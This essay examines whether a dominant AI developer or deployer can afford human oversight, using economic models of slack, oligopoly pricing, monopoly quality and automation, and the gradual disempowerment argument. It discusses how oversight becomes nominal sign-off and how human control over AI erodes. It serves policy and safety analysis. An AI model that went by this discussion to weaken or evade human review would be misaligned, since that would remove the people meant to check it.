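# Whether market concentration relieves competitive pressure to remove human oversight

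## The claim and the terms it depends on

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people have the information, time and authority to check, correct or stop what an AI system does. Oversight costs money, slows decisions and sometimes lowers performance, and these losses together make up the oversight burden. Economists and AI safety researchers disagree about how much of that burden firms and states will keep accepting while they compete, and whether an organisation with few serious competitors would accept more.

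The case for concentration is that an actor without close rivals does not face competitive pressure to drop human oversight. Competitive pressure is the prospect of losing customers, funding or territory, or of not surviving, because a rival avoids a burden that one bears. Oversight takes money or time, so a rival that drops it can charge less or move faster and gain customers. The others then drop it too, to avoid losing more, even if every one of them would have preferred to keep it.

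Vipra and Korinek (2023) gave an early version of this claim in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. They wrote that if competition leads developers to skimp on safety research, monopoly by a responsible developer is "preferable to breakneck competition", because society gains time to understand and regulate the technology. Weaker competition may let a dominant firm afford oversight, but the firm could still choose not to fund it, so the argument also depends on their condition that the developer be "responsible".

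### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the larger argument that the worry about lost oversight belongs to. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture. It can happen without a machine rebellion, even if each AI system does just what its owner asks.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why institutions serve people as well as they do now. Voting, strikes, boycotts and consumer choices have some effect, but they think the larger reason is that institutions cannot run without people. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend, and people have wages because firms need their work. Governments likewise need taxpayers, soldiers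 and officials, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces.

Cheaper machine alternatives weaken these ties. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink, and so does the spending that used to steer production. A strike puts less pressure on an employer who can run more copies of a model. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on revenue from oil or a similar source and depends less on its population. No economy has yet run without human labour, so this comparison is about as close as they can get to historical evidence.

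In this argument, competition gives firms and states a reason to replace people with AI. Firms that keep strict human oversight would fall behind firms that cede control to AI, perhaps until they can no longer compete. States that rely on people for defence or economic planning would fall behind states that do not. This reason disappears without rivals, but Kulveit and colleagues also list incentives that would apply to a monopolist. A developer can copy a model for the price of the computing power, while a human specialist takes years to train, and an AI official does not build an independent power base as a human official might.

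Disempowerment also includes more than the loss of oversight. A bank with no competitors might keep fifty reviewers with full authority over its lending system and dismiss several thousand clerks. The clerks would lose their economic influence even though oversight remained.

### Real review and nominal sign-off

To see what oversight involves in practice, suppose a bank gives its loan applications to an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The agent reads payslips and credit records and recommends approval or refusal for 1,000 applications a day, and a human signs every decision. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each file, with the documents open, gets through 24 in an eight-hour day, so the bank needs 42 reviewers. If each reviewer instead signs off on 400 files a day, the bank needs only three, but each file gets 72 seconds.

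*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell these two banks apart. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. For the loan reviewer, sensing means seeing the applicant's documents as well as the agent's summary. Decision-making requires enough time to form a view. Intervention means the reviewer can stop the loan by refusing it, without losing a bonus. If one of these fails, the review is nominal. Similarly, an engineer who approves 2,000 lines of AI-written code because the automated tests passed has not reviewed it.

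Vipra and Korinek describe American hospitals where nurses can override an algorithm's assessment of a patient if a doctor approves, but face penalties if the algorithm turns out to be right. This gives nurses a reason to follow the algorithm even when they know it is wrong. In one dispute over a patient's death, an arbitrator found that hospital policy had pressured a nurse into following the algorithm, and ordered the employer to pay damages.

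Chin and colleagues add that control always depends on who has it and at what level. The bank's directors may control its lending policy while no employee really controls any single loan. This makes the effects of competition hard to observe from outside. A firm under pressure can cut the time reviewers spend on each file long before it cuts the number of reviewers, so its staffing and published policy may look unchanged.

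### Where concentration can occur

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. With AI, it matters which market is concentrated. Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build AI models, and deployers, such as banks, use those models in their work. States also use AI, and they compete with each other for security and territory as well as revenue.

The claim can hold in one of these places and fail in another. A developer without rivals might take a year to test each model, but if its customers included 200 banks competing for the same borrowers, each bank would have the same reason as before to give its reviewers 72 seconds. Vipra and Korinek thought it plausible that one or a few producers would make the leading models and many firms in many sectors would build on them. Conversely, the only hospital in a rural district can keep its nurses in charge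 without losing patients, while the developers that supply it cut their tests short to release first. A developer that dominates its home market may still answer to a government that wants speed because it fears a foreign rival.

### Share, rivals, lead and slack

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. It reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market, and the U.S. Department of Justice calls a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Four firms with 25 percent each give an index of 4 × 25² = 2,500. One firm with 70 percent and three with 10 percent each give 70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200, of which the leader contributes 4,900.

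Both of these markets have four firms, so a count of rivals would not distinguish them. The index does not measure the front-runner's lead, which is how far it is ahead of the next rival. For AI models, analysts usually express the lead in days or months. The lead most directly affects how long a developer can delay a release. A developer can spend two extra months on review and still release first if it is six months ahead, but not if it is three weeks ahead, whatever its share of sales.

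Slack means the resources an organisation has beyond what it needs to survive, which it can spend as it chooses. A company can have a large market share but little slack. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an essay in the Minnesota Law Review's online companion, describes a possible future in which four leading AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and competition holds their profit margins to about 1 percent, roughly that of American grocery stores. Among those four the index would be 2,500. Each would make a profit of $100 billion a year, but an additional oversight cost of 2 percent of sales would turn that into a loss of the same size.

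### The AI market in late 2026

How concentrated the market looks depends on what one counts. In Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business spending, Anthropic has 55 percent of what enterprises pay to call models from their own software, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent. A year earlier, the same three had 40, 27 and 21 percent. Measured by the sum of the squares of these shares, concentration rose from 2,770 to 4,067. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic and surveyed nearly 400 American business decision-makers for its report, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, an article in China's National Business Daily.

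Other firms lead on other measures. Of 162 enterprises that named a main platform for running AI agents in August, 33 percent chose OpenAI, 24 percent Google and 11 percent Anthropic, according to Marshall (2026), *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*. Among consumers, ChatGPT had more than 81 percent of sessions across six chatbots in September, according to an estimate in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). That share alone would put a concentration index based on sessions above 6,500.

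Payment records suggest a more fluid market. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Kharazian (2026) found that 44.8 percent of business customers on the corporate spending platform Ramp paid Anthropic in October and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, although only 56.8 percent paid for AI at all. At least 28 percent must therefore have paid both, and a customer with two suppliers can shift work between them fairly easily. Kharazian also found that 1 percent of businesses bring in 80 percent of the two companies' revenue from this group, so losing a few of them could hurt. The average price of model use had also fallen 21 percent in a month.

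AI developers' leads over their rivals are short. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose internal parameters anyone can download and run. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about four months in September. The gap varies by skill, and Barry found a longer one for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. These gaps are between closed models as a group and open ones. The top four models in Mozilla's ranking were all closed, so the front-runner's lead over its nearest rival is probably even shorter.

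### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

Today's market shares would matter more if they were likely to last. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If C(q) is the cost of producing a quantity q, this means that C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where Q₁ and Q₂ are the amounts two firms would produce to make up the total Q.

Vipra and Korinek argued in 2023 that the market for the most capable models tends toward concentration. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cost over $100 million, while answering one more query cost very little, so the average cost fell as use grew. One model could serve many industries with small changes. Early entrants could also secure chips, data and scarce engineers before their rivals. They expected intense competition among less capable models. *Neural Network Effects*, Korinek's summary for INET of later work with Vipra,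 reports that by October 2024, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4 and prices were close to running costs. Korinek still saw ways the market could become concentrated, including one in which the leading developer uses its own AI to build the next generation faster than anyone else can.

Goldstein and Salib reject the view that AI development is a natural monopoly. They argue that the fixed cost matters only relative to the size of the market, and that a training run of perhaps $1 billion is modest for a company expected to take in more than $13 billion in a year. Followers also pay much less than leaders. They cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months, and since performance rises only slowly with computing power, a developer can get close to the frontier for a fraction of the price. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, a better model than GPT-4,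 for just over $5 million, though that figure excludes the cost of earlier research.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a large user base protects a leading developer. Developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training reinforces the approaches that worked. User data contributes little to this process. Products also differ, so customers may keep paying for several. The argument covers only models, and Goldstein and Salib regard the markets for chips and cloud computing as substantially more concentrated.

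The 2026 figures support Goldstein and Salib on how fast followers catch up, but support them less on where the money goes. Open models cost businesses an average of $0.13 per million tokens (the chunks of text that models process), against about $0.70 for closed ones, 岳 reports. Yet businesses evidently pay a good deal for models that are a few months better. In Menlo Ventures' figures, open models account for 19 percent of enterprise usage but only 4 percent of spending, and the leading labs' share of all enterprise spending on AI deployment rose from 50 to 69 percent in a year.

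Anthropic has a dominant share of enterprise spending on model access, but it also has close rivals. Google's share fell by more than half in the same year that Anthropic's rose to 55 percent, and Anthropic could lose ground just as quickly, which makes a delay riskier. Under the claim about concentration, only an actor without close rivals gets relief from competitive pressure.

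## The case that a dominant firm can afford human oversight

Economists debated what firms do with secure profits long before AI became a concern. Several thought that a firm without close rivals could spend money on things that a hard-pressed firm would have to cut. Those who think a dominant firm can afford human oversight apply the same reasoning to a new expense.

### Secure profits, the quiet life and slack

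The economist Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), defended large firms against colleagues who thought that monopoly held back production. He compared investing while technology is changing to shooting at a target that moves jerkily. Few firms would start a very large project if they expected competitors to copy it at once, so they need something that protects them for a while, such as a patent, a long contract or a plant too expensive for others to build. Schumpeter thought the main benefit of being the only seller was protection from sudden disruption and room for long-range planning, more than the chance to charge high prices for a while. Economists now cite him mainly on innovation, but his reasoning applies to any spending that takes a long time to pay off.

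The British economist John Hicks gave a less flattering account in 1935, concluding that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." He observed that a monopolist's profit often changes very little near the most profitable level of output, so finding the exact best point may not be worth the effort, and managers may prefer to forgo some profit. *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money* (Alchian and Kessel, 1962) quotes the passage at length.

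In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described an organisation as a coalition of groups with different aims, and defined slack as the resources it receives beyond what it needs to hold that coalition together. Pitelis's *A Note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)* (2007) traces how they came to link slack with innovation. They had predicted that struggling firms would innovate more than successful ones, because firms look for new ideas mainly when they are in trouble. The evidence of the time did not support this. To explain why, they argued that "success tends to breed slack", and that slack pays for projects that some group inside the firm badly wants but managers would refuse when money is short.

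A safety team at an AI developer could be one of these groups. When money is tight, every extra reviewer it hires comes out of another team's budget, and that team will object. Slack lets the firm pay for more reviewers without cutting other teams' budgets.

### From Google to the alignment tax

The investor Peter Thiel turned the economists' observation into advice in *Zero to One* (2014), a book on start-ups. He compared Google with a restaurant in Mountain View, California, that has dozens of competitors nearby. The restaurant's owner can probably pay only the minimum wage and has to have relatives work the till. Google, Thiel wrote, has more freedom to care about its workers, its products and its effect on the world. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes the passage in *Book Review* (2019), including its most general claim: "Monopolists can afford to think about things other than making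 money; non-monopolists can't."

*Studies On Slack* (Alexander, 2020) explained the mechanism with imaginary animals. On one planet, an eye has three parts, which must evolve in order. Each part raises an animal's need for food by 1 percent, and none is any use without the other two. If competition is perfect, an animal with one part always loses to an animal with none, so eyes never evolve, although an animal with a whole eye would beat all the others. If competition is weaker, some animals with one or two parts survive long enough for their descendants to gain the third.

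On another of Alexander's planets, a solar flare kills every unshielded animal once an eon. Shielded animals need 1 percent more food. Between flares, the unshielded animals crowd out the shielded ones, so almost the whole population dies when the next flare comes.

Human oversight can help a firm improve its systems or protect it from serious failures. A bank that has reviewers record every error its lending system makes may need several years of records before it can use them to improve the system. A developer that has people watch its models for dangerous behaviour may see no return until something goes badly wrong. In both cases, a competitor that skips the expense does better in the meantime.

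Alexander's two real-world examples of slack used well are corporate laboratories. Bell Labs, owned by the telephone monopoly AT&T, helped invent the transistor and information theory. Xerox dominated photocopying for decades, and its PARC laboratory produced Ethernet and the graphical user interface. Both parent companies could wait ten or twenty years for a result.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, brought the argument to AI safety. In *The singularity as cognitive decoupling*, Millidge (2023) wrote, "An oligopoly can pay an alignment tax; a competitive equilibrium cannot." An oligopoly is a market with a few large sellers. The alignment tax is the money or performance a developer gives up to make an AI system act as people intend, and it can include losses from human oversight.

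Millidge reached this conclusion by treating AI systems as an evolving population. AI systems can copy themselves very easily, and the copies can specialise in thousands of different jobs. The versions that gain the most resources will spread, even if they have lost the traits that made them safe. Since evolution needs a population, variation and selection, Millidge would restrict all three. His ideal is a single aligned AI, and his second choice is a number of small general-purpose models that run the whole economy. He fears both that firms would cut their safety budgets and that competition among the AI systems themselves would undo successful alignment work.

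### A pricing example

A small calculation shows how much difference rivals can make. Suppose customers buy Q units of an AI service when the price is P = 100 − Q. Each unit costs a firm 40 to supply with human oversight and 36 without, so oversight costs 4 per unit. Assume at first that oversight brings the firm no extra revenue.

A monopolist with unit cost c earns (100 − Q − c) × Q, which is largest when Q = (100 − c)/2. With oversight, the monopolist sells 30 units at a price of 70 and earns 30 × 30 = 900. Without oversight, it sells 32 units at 68 and earns 32 × 32 = 1,024. Keeping oversight therefore costs it 124, about 12 percent of the profit it could have earned, but it remains very profitable.

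Now suppose that several firms sell the same service and customers always choose the cheapest. While all of them keep oversight, the price is 40 and none makes a profit. One firm then drops oversight, charges 39, and sells 61 units at a profit of 3 each, earning 183. Its rivals have to drop oversight too to win back their customers, and the price falls to 36. A firm that still keeps oversight can charge 40 and sell nothing, or charge 36 and lose 4 on every unit. Customers end up paying 4 less, no firm keeps oversight, and profits are zero again.

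The same numbers illustrate Hicks's point about the quiet life. A monopolist with oversight that carelessly sells 27 units instead of 30 still earns 33 × 27 = 891, only 1 percent below its maximum. If one of the price-cutting firms made even a small mistake that raised its costs, it would lose every customer.

Millidge's sentence is about oligopoly, which lies between these cases. In the Cournot model of oligopoly, each firm decides how much to supply, and the price settles where customers will buy the total. A firm with higher costs than its rivals loses some of its sales to them, but not all. The table gives one firm's profit in such a market when all its rivals have already dropped oversight.

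| Firms in the market | Profit if this firm keeps oversight | Profit if it drops oversight too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 348 | 455 |
| 4 | 92 | 164 |
| 16 | 0 | 14 |

The table supports Millidge up to a point. A firm with one rival gives up 23 percent of its profit by keeping oversight, but it survives. The loss rises to 44 percent with three rivals, and with fifteen the firm sells nothing.

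These profits exclude fixed costs, though, which are large for AI developers. If each of four firms also spent 100 on training its model, the firm that kept oversight would lose 8, while each firm without it would make at least 64. If the firms instead sold identical products and competed on price, even two would be enough to remove all the slack. AI developers do cut prices, but their products differ, so the actual market probably falls between the two models.

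Firms in an oligopoly may also avoid some kinds of competition. Schumpeter described three American car makers that by around 1940 made more than 80 percent of sales. For about fifteen years they had kept up with one another but refrained from certain aggressive tactics. Three or four AI developers might similarly avoid competing by reducing human oversight, although any of them could break such an understanding for months before its rivals noticed.

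### Oversight that pays for itself

Some oversight earns more than it costs, and a firm of any size can keep it. Suppose a bank needs 42 reviewers to read its loan files properly, but only three to sign them without reading. At $300 a day per reviewer, proper review costs an extra $11,700 a day. If it prevents bad loans that would have cost the bank $15,000 a day, the bank makes $3,300 a day more by keeping it, and a competitor that dismissed its reviewers would fall behind.

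Customers can also pay for oversight directly. In the pricing example, suppose they can recognise a service with oversight and will pay 5 more per unit for it. If rivals without oversight charge 36, a firm with it can charge almost 41, which covers its cost of 40, and take the whole market. Competition then forces the other firms to add oversight.

The dispute about concentration therefore concerns only oversight that loses a firm money. If proper review saved the bank $5,000 a day, keeping it would lose the bank $6,700 a day. The review might still be worth having for everyone else, because a creditworthy family that the system wrongly refuses can lose a house, while the bank loses one customer among thousands.

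The timing of the return also matters. An oversight system that costs 500 to set up and then saves 150 a year pays for itself in its fourth year. A dominant firm that cares only about money would buy it if it expected to survive that long. The case for concentration is strongest for this kind of oversight, because the firm doesn't need good intentions to invest in it. When the benefit goes entirely to outsiders, a dominant firm can still afford oversight, but its leaders have to choose to pay for it.

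### Profits that last

A firm that expects to lose its position next year has little reason to plan for the year after, and Schumpeter thought few monopolies were secure. The threat of a new product, he wrote, "disciplines before it attacks", so a businessman alone in his field can still feel he has competitors. He argued that, outside public utilities, a single seller could generally keep its position for decades only if it did not behave like a monopolist. His example was the Aluminum Company of America, which economists commonly called a monopoly. Between 1890 and 1929 the price of its basic product fell by about 88 percent, and its output rose from 30 metric tons to 103,400.

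This benefits buyers of aluminium, but it weakens the argument from slack. If the threat of entry makes a lone seller cut its costs as hard as a firm with rivals would, the seller will also face pressure to cut the cost of oversight.

According to Alexander, an incumbent is often protected because its challengers have no slack. Anyone who built a giant aircraft factory could compete with Boeing, but few people without Jeff Bezos's wealth could survive the years of losses before the first sale. A dominant AI developer does face challengers with slack, since Google and Amazon can pay for model development from their other businesses.

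Millidge was unsure that concentration would last. He noted in 2023 that general-purpose models were concentrating the market while cheaper computing and AI agents were fragmenting it. He thought AI could become many times cheaper to run, since the human brain uses far less energy than a cluster of chips, and he left open whether competition would use up the slack. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), he moved further from expecting a single winner. He judged a world with many AI powers more probable because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware is slow to expand and the gaps between competitors are narrow. This is consistent with his claim that an oligopoly can pay the tax, but it makes it less likely that one could do so for long.

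### Managers who control the money

Suppose the monopolist in the pricing example has a secure position and earns 900 a year with oversight. An investor who wants a 10 percent annual return would pay 9,000 for the company. An investor who planned to dismiss the reviewers would expect 1,024 a year and could pay up to 10,240. Shareholders who care only about money would sell to the second investor, or replace the managers with people who would dismiss the reviewers.

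Alchian and Kessel objected to the quiet life argument on the grounds that a monopolist may have no competitors for its customers, but investors still compete to own it. Ownership will tend to pass to whoever can get the most profit out of the firm. On this reasoning, a monopoly whose shares anyone can buy should pursue profit as hard as a competitive firm does.

Alchian and Kessel saw an important exception where something limits the profit that owners may take. American regulators allowed electricity companies and other licensed monopolies roughly the rate of return that competitive firms earned. If a regulator caps the monopolist's profit at 900, the owners cannot keep the extra 124 from dismissing the reviewers, so oversight costs them nothing. Alchian and Kessel thought that a large unregulated company such as General Motors would behave similarly if it feared that very high profits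 would provoke the government. A dominant AI developer under close political scrutiny might therefore have more room for oversight than one with the same market share that nobody was watching.

A firm without market power can also get slack from patient investors. Alexander described stock markets as a way of moving future profits into the present, so that an inventor can work on fusion for ten years instead of selling lemonade. Investors have supported AI developers similarly, and their money can pay for reviewers as well as computing power. But they eventually expect it back, and a developer that needs more funding next year has to satisfy them.

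### Managers who want oversight

Even managers with money to spare and full control of it may prefer to spend it on something other than human oversight. Alchian and Kessel expected that when a profit limit meant other spending gave up little profit, managers would spend on lavish offices, large expense accounts, shorter hours and agreeable colleagues. They also applied the idea to data from the economist Gary Becker, in which monopolistic firms discriminated against Black workers more often than competitive firms did. A manager in a competitive firm who turned away good workers would give up profit that the owners could have kept. The same prejudice cost a firm sheltered from competition less, so its managers indulged it more.

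Cyert and March's account leads to a similar conclusion, since slack goes to projects with strong support inside the firm. A safety team without powerful allies may get nothing. When a firm has few outside rivals but its own groups are in conflict, Pitelis expects its managers to use slack to settle the conflict, which might mean a larger budget for whichever team complains the most. He also draws on the economist Edith Penrose, who thought that managers look for ways to use idle staff and equipment to expand, because using them costs the firm almost nothing extra. By that reasoning, managers would soon assign reviewers with spare time to new products.

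A commenter on *Studies On Slack* made a related point. Evolution could change an animal in hundreds of thousands of directions, so relaxing the competition does not by itself lead to an eye. Something also has to direct the changes toward one. Similarly, a rich developer could spend its money in countless ways, and human oversight is only one of them.

The preference for what Hicks called a quiet life could either preserve human oversight or weaken it. A manager who dislikes upheaval may leave an existing review department alone, since dismissing 39 people is unpleasant and the added profit hardly matters. But real review takes effort and regularly produces bad news, so a comfortable manager may also be happy to let the reviewers stop reading the files. Hospitals and banks have had slack for long enough to provide some evidence of which happens more often.

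### Whether more slack is always better

Alexander expected the best results somewhere between too much competition and none. He wrote that monopolies can stop trying, and that Xerox invented much of the personal computer in its own laboratory but was not the first company to bring it to market.

Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, tested a version of this idea on 264 functional departments of two multinational corporations. They expected slack to let people experiment more, but also to make managers less disciplined about choosing projects and ending bad ones. They therefore predicted that innovation would rise with slack up to a point, then fall as the loss of discipline outweighed the benefit of extra experiments. Their data supported this prediction.

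The loss of discipline matters more for oversight than the innovation result does. Nohria and Gulati (1997), in *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?*, report that departments with too much slack become complacent and their controls grow lax. Human oversight is a control, so if the same thing happened at an AI developer, the firm could have plenty of money for reviewers and still check its systems badly because nobody insisted that the reviewers do the work.

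Both of Nohria and Gulati's papers rely on surveys of departments in large corporations, so they do not compare a monopolist with a firm in a competitive market. Terry Mousa and Chowdhury (2014), in *The relationship between organizational slack and innovation*, used company records from a large sample of listed American firms from 1993 to 2011. They found a similar relationship between financial slack and spending on research and development, including during economic downturns. Other researchers have found that slack only helps innovation, or only harms it, so the upside-down U remains disputed. Research spending is also an imperfect measure of oversight, since a firm can spend more on research without checking the results more carefully.

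## The case that a dominant firm would still remove human oversight

A firm that no rival can drive out of business still has a reason to remove human oversight, because it keeps whatever it saves. In the pricing example, a monopolist gives up 124 of profit by keeping oversight, while one of four firms gives up 72. The monopolist gives up more because it sells more units and would save on each of them, though it can bear the loss more easily.

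Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, accept part of the case for concentration. They argue that AI companies spend less on safety when they race, because speed is worth more when they have rivals. But they expect that a company certain to be first would invest in safety only as far as regulators, courts and customers gave it reason to. If it could also keep out all future competitors, they think its market incentives to develop AI responsibly would probably be weaker but would not disappear.

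Askell and her co-authors assume, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit, though they do not find this plausible. Most of the relevant economic models make the same assumption, so they show what a dominant firm has reason to do when nobody in charge values oversight for its own sake.

### Owners and entrants

Alchian and Kessel's point that investors compete to own a monopoly matters even if nobody makes a takeover bid. Dismissing the reviewers in the pricing example would add 1,240 to the value of the company's shares, so a chief executive who owns 1 percent of them would gain 12.4. A chief executive who keeps the reviewers has to explain to the other shareholders why the company gave up the 1,240. The saving appears in next year's accounts, while the accident that the reviewers would have prevented may happen under a later chief executive, or never. A founder who holds most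 of the votes can ignore these pressures, but oversight then depends on what the founder wants.

Entrants are the other source of pressure, as Schumpeter argued. Askell and colleagues cite a 1980 argument by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz that monopolists will try to outspend rivals on research to prevent a duopoly. The pricing example shows why they might. Without oversight, one firm earns 1,024, while two firms earn 455 each. A monopolist therefore loses 569 if a rival gets in, and the rival gains only 455. The monopolist has reason to spend more on staying alone than the rival would spend on entering, at least if the rival brings nothing new. (With a new product the comparison can change, because the product would partly replace profits that the monopolist already earns.)

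A developer that uses its money and engineers to stay ahead has less of both for oversight. Even with no current rival, it might shorten its testing to keep one from emerging. But Askell and colleagues also cite research on races without a finish line, in which the front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead over the second company grows. Leads were short in late 2026, and no AI developer seems to have one large enough to relax.

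### Quality for the marginal buyer

Even with patient owners and no possible entrants, a monopolist may provide less oversight than its customers would pay for. The economist Michael Spence explained why in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975). When a firm charges everyone the same price, it values an improvement in quality by how much the improvement lets it raise that price. The price depends on the marginal buyer, the customer closest to not buying. Other customers may value the improvement much more, but they would have bought anyway, and the firm can't tell from the price how much they value it.

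Suppose a company sells an AI service that reads medical scans to 100 clinics. Fifty of them treat complicated cases. Each would pay up to 90 for the service alone, and up to 120 if a radiologist also checked the results. The other fifty treat routine cases and would pay 80 without the check and 82 with it. Serving a clinic costs the company 40, and the radiologist adds 10. The company has four sensible options:

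| Service | Price | Clinics that buy | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a radiologist | 80 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Without a radiologist | 90 | 50 | 2,500 |
| With a radiologist | 82 | 100 | 3,200 |
| With a radiologist | 120 | 50 | 3,500 |

The company leaves out the radiologist and charges 80, even though the clinics value the check at 16 on average and it costs only 10. If all 100 clinics had the check, the service's value would exceed its cost by 5,100, compared with 4,500 without it. The company ignores this gain because it sets its price by what routine clinics will pay, and each of them will pay only 2 more for the check.

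Under competition, half the clinics would have human oversight, whereas the monopolist provides it to none. If several companies offered both versions at cost, the clinics with complicated cases would pay 50 for the checked service and the others would pay 40 for the plain one. This outcome requires clinics to know whether the radiologist really reads the scans. Askell and colleagues doubt that customers can judge the safety of complex AI systems, and a customer who can't tell real review from nominal sign-off will not pay extra for the review.

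The company can also provide too much oversight. Suppose the clinics that would pay 90 for the plain service value the check at 5, and the ones that would pay 80 value it at 14. The average is 9.5, less than the check costs, but the company still adds the check because it can then raise its price from 80 to 94 without losing a sale. *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency* (Sibly, 2003) reports that Eytan Sheshinski, who analysed the same problem in 1976, also found that a monopolist's quality could be too high or too low. Spence's argument therefore predicts too little oversight only if the customers who care most about it are the ones who would buy regardless. That seems likely for a hospital that already depends on a system and has no alternative, but nobody has measured it for AI services.

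Sibly describes a kind of quality that a monopolist has especially little reason to provide. Households value high water pressure partly because firefighters may need it, but they don't use more water because of it. The water company therefore earns nothing from this added value, and under two common assumptions about costs it supplies less pressure than would be efficient. The ability to stop an AI system in an emergency may be similar, in that customers value it but don't use the system more because of it.

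A monopolist earns more when it can sell several versions than when it must choose a single quality. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) studies a seller that knows how tastes vary but cannot tell which buyer is which. In the example, the company could sell the plain service for 80 and the checked one for just under 110. A clinic with complicated cases would choose the checked service, because it would gain slightly more than the 10 it would gain from the plain one. Profit would rise to about 5,000, and half the clinics would get the service with a radiologist.

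But the company now has a reason to make the plain service worse. Suppose the plain service flags uncertain scans for the clinic's own doctor to check, and that the flag costs nothing to run. Without the flag, the plain service is worth 76 to a complicated clinic and 78 to a routine one. The company can sell it to the routine clinics for 78. The complicated clinics no longer want it at that price, so the company can charge them almost the full 120 for the radiologist. Removing this means of human oversight raises the company's profit by 400, to about 5,400.

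Spence suggested that limits on a monopolist's rate of return might work well when quality varies. Alchian and Kessel's argument about capped profits supports this, since an owner who can't keep the savings has less reason to cut costs. To set quality directly, a regulator would need to know how much all customers value it on average, which Spence thought would be hard to determine.

### A model in which a monopolist holds back

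In the best formal argument on the other side, a dominant firm has a selfish reason for restraint. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts from the fact that workers are also customers. When a firm replaces a worker with AI, the worker has less to spend and every firm in the sector loses some sales. The firm that replaced the worker keeps the whole saving but bears only part of the loss.

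The model has N identical firms, each with the same number of tasks. A human does a task for a wage w and AI does it for c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and each further task is harder to integrate. If a firm automates a share a of its tasks, its integration cost, averaged over all its tasks, is ka²/2, where k measures how difficult integration is.

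Displaced workers recover part of their wages through new jobs or benefits. They would have spent some of the rest on the sector's products. Call this lost spending L per displaced worker. The firms divide the sector's sales equally, so a firm that displaces a worker loses only L/N itself. Its profit per task therefore changes by

sa − (L/N)a − ka²/2 − (its share of the sales lost through rivals' automation).

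The firm cannot influence the last term, so it ignores it. Automating slightly more adds s − L/N − ka to its profit, and the firm continues until this reaches zero:

a = (s − L/N)/k.

If the result is below zero, the firm automates nothing, and if it is above one, the firm automates everything. Rivals' decisions do not appear in the formula, so each firm makes the same choice whatever it expects the others to do. The firms therefore cause the fall in sales even when they all foresee it. If they decided together, they would count the whole of L and choose (s − L)/k, which is also what a monopolist would choose alone.

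Suppose the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3, so the saving is 0.7. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their wages and used to spend half their income in the sector, so L = 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. With k = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Firms | Share of tasks automated | Each firm's gain per task, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.061 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 0.046 |
| 5 | 63% | 0.022 |
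| Very many | 70% | 0 |

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a monopolist automates half as much as firms in a crowded market and makes more money. When there are very many firms, lost sales and integration costs cancel out all their savings on wages. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect excess automation to be worst in fragmented industries that use the most capable AI, rather than at dominant technology firms.

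In this example, concentration halves automation, but the monopolist still automates 35 percent of its tasks. It stops there only because automating the next task would cost more in integration and lost sales than it would save in wages.

A firm that dominates its market without owning all of it gets part of this relief. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider a market of N firms in which M decide jointly and so bear M/N of the lost sales. If three of five firms decided jointly, they would automate 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.35 = 49 percent of their tasks, and the other two would stay at 63 percent. A single firm with 60 percent of sales should have much the same incentive as the group of three.

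### When the relief disappears

The monopolist's restraint depends on L, which is small if the displaced workers bought little from the firm. If they spent 2 percent of their income in the sector instead of half, L would fall to 0.014, and a monopolist would automate 68.6 percent of its tasks, compared with 70 percent when there are very many firms. A developer that sells AI models to banks is probably close to this case, because the people it dismisses were not important customers and their spending cuts mainly affect landlords and supermarkets.

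Cheaper AI also weakens the relief from market concentration. If the cost of AI falls from 0.3 to zero in the original example, firms in a crowded market automate all their tasks and the monopolist automates 65 percent. The gap is still 35 percentage points, but the monopolist now automates most of its tasks. If integration is easier instead, with k = 0.35 and the original costs, the monopolist also automates everything and the gap disappears.

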